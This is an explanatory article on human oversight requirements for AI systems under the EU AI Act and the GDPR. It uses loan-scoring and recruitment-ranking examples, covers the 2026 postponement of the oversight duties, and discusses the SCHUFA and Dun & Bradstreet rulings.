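# Human oversight requirements for AI systems, and the systems people cannot effectively oversee

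## What it means for a person to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system in use and can disregard, correct or stop it. Engineers and psychologists have studied this task for decades in aircraft cockpits and nuclear plants, and two European laws now extend it to many other settings. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them. A system counts as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or lending, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights against some automated decisions made about them without meaningful human involvement. Critics argue that certain systems work too fast, handle too many cases or are too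 complex for any person to oversee. They usually cite self-driving cars and large-scale data analytics.

Lending falls under both laws, so a bank's loan-scoring system can serve as an example. The software uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to calculate a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. Suppose a software firm developed it and sold it to the bank. Under the AI Act's definitions, given in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition, the firm is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

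Privacy law uses different terms. In the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, here the bank. Scoring an applicant is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The AI Act uses the same definition, but the Act's oversight duty does not yet bind anyone who scores loans. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the starting date for credit assessment and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

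### Three arrangements

The bank can have people oversee its scoring system in three ways. The first is to have a loan officer approve every decision before the applicant receives an answer. This is usually called "human in the loop".

Or the system can send out its answers by itself while the officer follows them on a screen and can hold back a refusal or reverse an approval. That officer is "on the loop". Both officers do case-by-case review, meaning they examine individual outputs, though the officer at the screen may look at only a few.

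The third possibility is system-level control, in which nobody looks at individual applications. The bank's risk department tests the system before launch, sets the score below which the system refuses a loan, compares refusal rates between groups of applicants every month, audits a sample of old files, and can shut the system down.

### A gate or a switch

"In" and "on" are spatial metaphors that people use loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose asking instead whether the process would produce a decision without this person. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day and sends all its loan officers home on Tuesday. A bank that needs the officers to produce decisions sends out no answers that day, while a bank that doesn't need them sends out 2,000, including any mistakes the officers would have caught.

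A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process always reaches a decision when nobody from outside intervenes, but the person can prevent, modify or override that decision. Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive and the second corrective, and compare them to a gate and a switch.

The difference between approving a decision and being able to veto it can be hard for a loan officer to see. One screen reads "the loan goes out when you click yes", another "the loan goes out in ten minutes unless you click no". If the officer doesn't respond, the loan is delayed under the first design but goes out under the second. An influential scale of automation from 2000, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, places these designs at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as though the second only gave the machine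 a little more authority. Baum and Laux instead see the human role in the second design as different in kind.

The approving officer is therefore part of the decision her signature helps to make, so she is badly placed to check it independently. The officer at the second screen stands outside a process that runs without her. If she reverses a refusal, she becomes a necessary cause of that outcome, but her role in the process as a whole stays corrective. Where the rules require a sign-off, even a routine signature is a step the decision cannot proceed without. An officer who inspects a decision and leaves it alone when no sign-off is required has not changed the outcome, but her watching matters because she would have stopped a bad decision.

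Which definition applies depends on what counts as the process. Suppose the bank lets the system approve high scores and refuse low ones, and sends the middle band to an officer. Taken as a single process, this fits neither definition, because only some decisions need the officer. If it is treated as two processes, the officer is in the loop for the middle band, and the rest may have no reviewer. When the bank says it has "a human in the loop", that is true only for customers in the middle band.

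Baum and Laux argue that human oversight in the legal sense is always corrective. This describes most of the AI Act's rule well, but not all of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act thus counts a requirement for prior approval as human oversight.

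### Control without looking at single cases

People can also exercise system-level control at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish three timings within the corrective role. Synchronous control can still change the decision at hand, even after a delay, as when the bank holds the day's letters overnight and an officer can pull one out before the morning post. Asynchronous control comes too late for the individual applicant. An auditor who finds in March that the system undervalued self-employed people in February can have it adjusted for April, but the February refusals have already gone out. Anticipatory control comes before any decision, when the bank sets the limits within which the system may act, such as a maximum loan or a class of applicants that it may never refuse by itself.

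In Baum and Laux's account, setting limits in advance counts as control only if the limits concern a live process in a particular setting, and people can inspect the results and revise the limits. A cut-off score qualifies if the bank reviews it every quarter, but not if nobody can change it after installation, in which case it is part of the product's design.

The literature disagrees about what counts as oversight. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by its data protection supervisor, concentrates on real-time oversight, on the grounds that only then can an operator step in before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view and describes at least three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by people who watch aggregate behaviour and can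 retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce rules and contracts. A loan officer who sees forty files a day could hardly notice that the system refuses slightly too many applicants from one district. An analyst with a year of data could notice, but too late for the people already refused. Because the layers catch different errors, none can simply replace another.

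Baum and Laux suggest that people may still be able to control a system through limits set in advance, even when its speed, opacity and scale prevent them from controlling it by reacting to its outputs. This possibility matters for the critics' case. Baum and Laux have in mind AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, and they have not yet fully developed the idea.

### Why the position alone is not enough

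A person can be in the right position to oversee an AI system and still fail to do so. The most common reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with a queue of files, each marked with a score, will find it easy to follow the scores. She may also hesitate to overrule the machine for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The European Union's report concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision becomes in effect an automated one.

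For this reason, Baum and Laux define an overseer by more than the person's place in the causal chain. The person must be systematically prepared, and must be able to monitor operations consciously and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no settled measure of what is safe enough. By their definition, an officer who clicks "approve" on every file is not an overseer despite being in the loop, while a well-trained colleague who checks far fewer files from outside the loop may be one.

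An overseer can also lose independence gradually. After five years with the scoring system, an officer's sense of what a risky applicant looks like may come partly from the scores. Baum and Laux call such a judgement hybrid, because she could not have formed it without the machine. They contrast it with complementary judgement, in which the person reaches a view by separate means and then compares it with the system's output. Hybrid judgement can help someone who does the job, such as a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality display. It is a weakness in someone whose job is to catch the system's errors, because she will tend to make the same errors.

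### The levels of driving automation

A driver may hold several of these roles at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver can at most adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the industry's six-level scale. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver remains in charge. A Level 0 car gives warnings or momentary help such as emergency braking, a Level 1 car assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 car does so only under certain conditions, and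 the person at the wheel must resume driving when the car issues a take-over request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for, and a Level 5 car would drive anywhere a human driver could.

In terms of the three arrangements, the Level 2 driver is on the loop at every moment. The Level 3 driver may stop watching but stays on call. In a Level 4 car with no one at the wheel, people mostly control the system as a whole, sometimes with remote staff who can assist.

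### Where the policy idea came from

Terms such as "human-in-the-loop" have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the question was whether a machine may select and attack a target without a human decision. They entered EU technology policy through an independent expert group that the European Commission set up in June 2018 (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements was human agency and oversight, to be achieved through human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command approaches, the last of which is close to system-level control. The guidelines were not binding. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better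 together* that the guidelines tied oversight to human autonomy, whereas the AI Act presents it as a way to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the purpose is autonomy, a human presence may have value even when it does not reduce errors, but the Act's purpose is met only if oversight prevents or reduces those risks.

### When the system is better than its checker

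The bank presumably bought its scoring system because the scores predict repayment better than its officers did. Suppose the system is wrong about 5 applicants in 100, an officer working alone is wrong about 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree about 14 applicants in 100. The officer will be right in 4.5 of those cases and the system in 9.5, or roughly two-thirds. If the officer overrides the system at every disagreement, the errors double from 5 to 10, because her judgement has replaced the system's. If she never overrides it, the errors stay at 5 and her review makes no difference.

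A loan officer who oversees an AI system improves its decisions only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Sometimes she can tell which cases those should be, as when a telephone call reveals that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, which was not in the system's data. But she gets little feedback to help her choose well, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

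Gaube and colleagues list three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before. The person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors, or work with it so that the two together outperform either alone. Someone whose judgement is worse than the system's may manage the first, but the other two require her to recognise mistakes in a system that makes fewer of them than she does. Corrêa and colleagues, who on the whole favour human oversight, accept that technology is the better overseer where the scale of the information and the accuracy required go far beyond human capability, as in monitoring electricity distribution. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR exempts a system from its human safeguards merely because it performs well, so a person may have to check a system that is used precisely because it outperforms her.

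## What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. For a recruitment system that ranks job applicants, these duties usually fall on two different companies, the one that builds the system and the one that uses it.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works. The software extracts facts from each CV and the job description, converts both into lists of numbers, scores how closely they match, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. If 300 people apply for a post and the system shortlists 20, the recruiter chooses among those 20 and may never open the other 280 applications.

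Annex III lists hiring among the high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated tool for matching and ranking as an example. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a ranking system is unlikely to qualify. In an example about matching jobseekers with vacancies, the Commission rules out the exemption because the recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't help the provider either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

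### Designing for oversight

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A button that lets the recruiter reject a ranking would not meet this requirement if she had no information for judging the ranking. But the Act sets no measure of effectiveness, such as a share of errors that overseers should catch, and there is disagreement about what follows when no design makes effective oversight possible.

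The provider cannot rely only on testing before launch, because people must be able to oversee the system during use. But Article 14(1) does not require anyone to review each output. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), accepts in its guide to Article 14 that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, though it wants a person present at some point in the process. It also expects more checks and stronger governance where people are less able to oversee the system. An employer could read this as support for system-level control, such as comparing each month how the system ranks men and women. The guide is not binding, and AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the EU amended the Act.

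Article 14(2) directs human oversight particularly at risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those include risk management under Article 9, which requires the provider of the ranking system to look for risks such as a tendency to mark down applicants with career breaks, reduce them through better data and design, and test the result. If the tests show that the system still underrates people who return from parental leave, the provider can address the remaining risk through oversight by making the system flag their applications for a recruiter to read.

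The provider must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer with 300 applications and one recruiter will be tempted to reject everyone ranked below 20 without reading their applications. Whether that counts as misuse depends partly on the provider's advertising, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales material, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. A provider can hardly call it misuse if its brochure promises employers that they will never have to read another CV.

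Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that sends out rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that only sorts files. The provider can build measures into the software, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to measures built into the software. If the provider cannot make the software explain a score, for example, it can still tell the employer to have a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. Either way, the provider must decide on the measures before it sells the system and, under Article 13, describe them in the instructions for use.

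### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it. The Act largely leaves open how to do this, so the entries below for the provider and the employer are examples.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What the provider builds | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for different jobs and groups of applicants; an alert when scores leave their usual range | Has recruiters study the error rates and respond to alerts |
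| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the CV before the score | Allows enough time to read the CV |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A note of what raised or lowered each score | Explains to recruiters that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of success in the job |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Access to all 300 applications and a control that moves people on or off the shortlist | Lets recruiters depart from the ranking |
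| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control that holds every application and sends no rejections | Decides who may use it and keeps a manual procedure ready |

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities. A system that ranks applications overnight hardly needs the instant stop that a surgical robot does, so its provider could reasonably offer a simple pause. But the phrase does not appear in Article 14(1), so a provider that relies on it to leave out one of the abilities must still deliver a system that people can effectively oversee.

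When an AI system ranks 300 job applicants and shows a recruiter only a shortlist of 20, she can remove someone the system overrated but cannot rescue someone it underrated. Article 14(4)(d) refers to the system's output, which here is the ranking of all 300 applicants. A provider that hides the other 280 therefore gives the recruiter no practical way to reverse most of the output. Showing her the full list solves the legal problem more readily than the practical one, because she or her employer bought the software to avoid reading 300 CVs.

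The Act requires only that the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider does not have to show that they resist it. AESIA's guide lists "forced error" among its awareness measures. In the ranking system, this could mean occasionally placing an obviously unsuitable applicant near the top to see whether the recruiter notices, which would give the employer some evidence of whether she is paying attention.

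The duty to make the output interpretable takes into account the tools and methods available, so the provider's choice of technique matters. Punzi and colleagues describe older systems, which compare keywords, as comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. A keyword system can show the recruiter that an applicant lost points because the CV never mentions "bookkeeping", though it may miss that the same applicant "kept the accounts" for six years. Newer systems represent the meaning of whole passages as numbers, which catches the second phrase but gives the recruiter much less to inspect.

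The difficulty grows when the provider builds its product on another company's language model. The provider remains responsible for the finished recruitment system but may lack the information about the model that it needs to show compliance. Punzi and colleagues, who developed their checklist with a bank's software and compliance teams, warn that this lack of transparency can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system meaningfully. To address this, Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

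### Two people for remote identification

Article 14(5) requires people to check remote identifications, not just to be able to check them. Two people must do this, each with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't apply to the ranking system, which doesn't identify anyone remotely.

To keep the burden small, the Act's preamble provides that the two people may work for the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that it can be enough for the system to record their separate confirmations in its logs. Article 12 requires these systems to log who carried out the checks.

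The two-person requirement has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so national legislators can remove the second check in many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm. When police search recorded material, the European Commission's *Article 26* still prohibits them from taking a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. They also need authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

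### What the employer has to do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 14 alone would not require the deployer to assign anyone. What is necessary depends on the task. A recruiter who oversees the ranking system needs to understand the job she is hiring for and the system's known weaknesses, but she doesn't need to be able to program it.

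Authority is probably the easiest of these to grant on paper and withhold in practice. If the recruiter may depart from the ranking but must justify each departure to her manager, and never has to justify following it, she will soon learn that following it is safer. The Act leaves such matters largely to the employer, which may organise its staff and resources as it chooses, provided it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

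The employer must also follow the system's instructions for use. If they require someone to read a sample of rejected applications and nobody does, the employer breaches Article 26 even if the provider has met all its own obligations. The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls, such as the job description, are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it cannot blame the provider for a shortlist that results from a poor description.

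The employer must also monitor how the system works as a whole. Monitoring across many vacancies can show that applicants over 50 rarely reach the shortlist. If the employer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. Under the Act, banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules of financial services law.

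This kind of monitoring needs records. Article 12 requires the provider to build a system that logs events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the employer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act does not expressly require a recruitment system's logs to record the recruiter's changes, but if they do, the employer can see how often she departed from the ranking. If she never did so in 40 vacancies, the employer would have good reason to ask whether she was still checking, though this would not prove that she had stopped.

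An employer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people, including job applicants, must tell them it is using the system. Before it introduces a high-risk system at the workplace, for example to decide on promotions, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. Article 27 requires public employers, and some private deployers such as banks that score loan applicants, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe how they will put human oversight into practice.

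An employer also becomes a provider under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could fall into the last category and owe all the duties in Article 14 itself. But if the chatbot's maker presents it as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude hiring, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat the chatbot as high-risk from the start, with its maker as the provider.

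### What changed in July 2026

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for all Annex III systems, including the ranking system, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that Annex I covers. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and the appointment of national authorities was slow.

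The postponement did not change the wording of the oversight duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the amending text, contains no changes to Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 or 26. The legislators did relax a related duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough knowledge of AI. They now have to take measures that support such knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still imposes the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

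For systems already on the market when the duties start, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amendment's preamble, a system counts as on the market from the date the provider first lawfully sold that type and model in the EU or put it into service. A provider that launches its ranking system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14, and employers using it would have no duties under Article 26 either. Recruitment software tends to get frequent updates, so how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on which changes count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

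### Products with their own safety law

The new Article 2(13) affects products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. It allows specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 to be limited where that law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and requirements are affected. Either the European Parliament or the Council can block its proposals.

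The Commission could limit the human oversight requirements, among others. If it found that medical device law protected patients at least as well as Article 14(4)(e), the rule on stopping the system, it could relax that rule for medical devices. It could not limit Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the device. Nor could it limit the requirements for the ranking system, because Article 2(13) covers only high-risk systems in the product category.

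The amendment also removed some systems from the direct scope of Article 14. It moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sectoral law applies in place of most of the Act, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028. Cars were already in that part and fall under vehicle law. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance in a product no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. As a result, fewer products will contain a high-risk system.

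### Guidelines and fines

The Commission has not yet published guidelines on how to comply with Article 14, so companies that want official advice have to rely on national guides such as AESIA's. Its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission has announced separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, and the 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the subjects it has to cover. It is also taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the impact assessment under Article 27, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

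Under Article 99, providers whose systems fail the oversight requirements of Article 14 and deployers that neglect their oversight duties under Article 26 will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps", so the maximum fine for such a firm with a turnover of €100 million fell from €15 million to €3 million. The amendment also allowed fines for companies that fail to give the provider of a high-risk system the cooperation that Article 25 requires.

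National authorities will enforce most of this, and they can also use warnings and other non-monetary measures. If the same company or group makes both a recruitment system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office generally takes over supervision. The office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies with an order. The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until December 2027, however, no authority can fine the maker of a ranking system for breaching Article 14.

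## What the GDPR requires, and how the two laws differ

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has applied since May 2018, so a bank whose software refuses loans already has to comply with it. Unlike the AI Act, which regulates the system, Article 22 concerns an individual decision and the person it affects.

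### Profiling is allowed

The GDPR allows profiling that follows its general rules. A bank may, for example, score all its customers every night to choose who receives a credit card brochure. It needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customers' own interests do not outweigh. Under Article 5, it must treat customers fairly, keep their data accurate and use no more of it than it needs. If a customer objects to profiling for direct marketing, the bank has to stop profiling them for that purpose.

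Article 22 applies to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Withdrawing a housing benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may not change the applicant's legal position, but recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. Its other example is online recruitment without human intervention.

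Work allocated by an app is a harder case. *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, a commentary on the case law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how the District Court of Amsterdam assessed drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary or permanent, how they would influence the drivers' behaviour and how much money the drivers stood to lose.

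Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the phrase "the right not to be subject to" makes Article 22 a prohibition or a right that each person has to invoke. If people have to invoke it, a bank can automate every refusal and wait for complaints, whereas a prohibition requires the bank to have a justification before it automates any. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) reports that the EU's data protection authorities and most of the literature read Article 22 as a prohibition. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed that reading a year later in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if nobody invokes it.

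### Three exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three cases. A company may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that scores online applications will usually rely on the contract or on consent. The exception for decisions authorised by law suits public tasks, and recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion.

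Under Article 22(3), a bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least give the applicant the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. She can ask for a loan officer to look at her file, tell the officer that a debt listed in it belongs to somebody else, and challenge the refusal. Under Article 12, the bank normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request.

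Article 22 doesn't list the safeguards that a law must include when it authorises solely automated decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert criticised this in 2022 as vague drafting. The CJEU has since filled much of the gap in its SCHUFA judgment, drawing on recital 71. It held that such a law must require the controller to use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination, and must give people at least the same three rights. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as health records. Solely automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

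Critics have compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because of these exceptions. Lazcoz and de Hert called it an unenforceable, second-class right, much like its predecessor in a 1995 directive, which authorities rarely enforced and companies easily got around. That was a little too harsh even at the time. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority had fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly for managing riders automatically without the safeguards required by Article 22(3). The CJEU has since interpreted the article twice, both times in favour of the person the decision was about.

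### When a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay from the past behaviour of others with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions about loans.

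The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain its score. The lender must explain its decision but can't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether an agency already makes a solely automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

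The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The court found that all three conditions were met. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The calculation is profiling, and in this case software did it. The score also affected OQ significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An agency whose score plays a "determining role" in the lender's choice therefore needs one of the three exceptions for the scoring itself. German law might provide one, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

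The judges wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting up the work. Otherwise, one company could calculate the score and call it preparation, while another issued the refusal under a person's name.

The ruling's reach is less certain. "Almost all cases" was a finding about German banks, not a legal threshold. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual limit. The score almost certainly plays a determining role if the bank's officers refuse 990 of them, and probably doesn't if they refuse 600 after weighing other evidence. The judgment sets no cutoff between those figures. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. A bank that scores its own applicants might fall under the same broad concept of a decision, but the gap that worried the court is smaller there because the bank both makes the decision and knows how it calculated the score.

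### What the applicant may learn about the score

A person can contest a decision properly only if she knows what it was based on. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak.

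The CJEU held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles by which it had actually used the customer's data to reach this result. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not satisfy this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, an applicant refused a loan could be told that they would have passed with two fewer missed payments.

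Trade secrets no longer justify a flat refusal of the kind OQ received. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. National authorities had already been moving in this direction. The Future of Privacy Forum describes decisions in Austria and Iceland that ordered companies to disclose the inputs to a credit or marketing score, how those inputs affected it, and why a person had received that score.

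This judgment both weakens and supports the case of critics who consider some systems too complex to oversee. The bank has to explain only how this applicant's data led to this result, not how its whole model works. But if it cannot explain that, it cannot lawfully let the model refuse loans on its own.

### When a person's involvement counts

The GDPR does not define "solely", so a company might put an employee at the end of an automated process and claim that a human decides. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an officer routinely applies the scores without any real influence on the result, the decisions are still solely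 automated.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that a decision can remain solely automated even when a competent person has the final say, if nobody has given that person clear instructions or training on when to follow the software and when not to. It bases this on a Portuguese decision against a university that monitored exams with software, and on court cases about Dutch applicants for gun licences and Austrian jobseekers.

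The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such a review in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said employees had looked at the cases, but it did not make clear what influence they had on the outcome or what qualified them to judge it, and the court regarded their role as little more than symbolic.

The bank officer's involvement therefore counts if she sees the application and supporting documents as well as the score, knows the grounds on which she may override it, has time to do so and sometimes does. The bank should also keep records that show this. A regulator will find it hard to prove from outside that a particular officer merely deferred to the score, but the Uber case suggests that a company can lose because it has no evidence of real review.

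A loan officer who monitors a stream of automated refusals and can stop any of them may be providing the oversight the AI Act requires. Under the GDPR, however, every refusal she lets through unread is still solely automated, because being able to intervene does not count as taking part in the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum made this point about the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and it applies to the final text too.

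### The two laws side by side

Lazcoz and de Hert distinguish two roles for people under Article 22. A company that wants to stay outside the prohibition needs a person to be an essential part of each decision. A company that uses the exception for contracts or consent needs a person only on request, after the automated decision. The AI Act adds an overseer who watches the system while it runs, whether or not any applicant complains.

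| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final decision |
| Who owes the duty | The controller, usually the bank, but also a credit agency whose score plays a determining role | The provider, for the design; the deployer, for assigning and supporting overseers |
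| Date of application | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| When the human acts | After the decision, at the applicant's request; a human who takes a meaningful part beforehand makes Article 22 inapplicable | During use, without a request |
| Claim of the affected person | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a challenge to the decision; also a complaint, a court action and damages | No right to a review of her case; a complaint to the authority and, under Article 86, an explanation |
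| What the human must be able to do | Reconsider this decision on all the relevant data and change it | Understand and monitor the system, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it |

The two laws overlap, but each covers some cases that the other doesn't. If a bank uses a fixed rule to automatically reject everyone with an income below €1,500 a month, Article 22 applies, but a rule this simple is probably not an AI system under the Act. If bank officers decide every application themselves with the help of an AI score, the bank may be outside Article 22, but its scoring system is still high-risk under the Act.

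The two laws also assign responsibility differently. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the deployer to be the controller while a system is in use, so a refused applicant would turn to the bank under both laws. The firm that built the software has more extensive duties than the bank under the AI Act but may have none to her under Article 22, because it usually either processes data only on the bank's behalf or never sees them. It is more likely to be a controller of the personal data it used to train and test the system. It is an open question whether a provider that determines a system's purpose and the data it needs can share the bank's responsibility as a joint controller.

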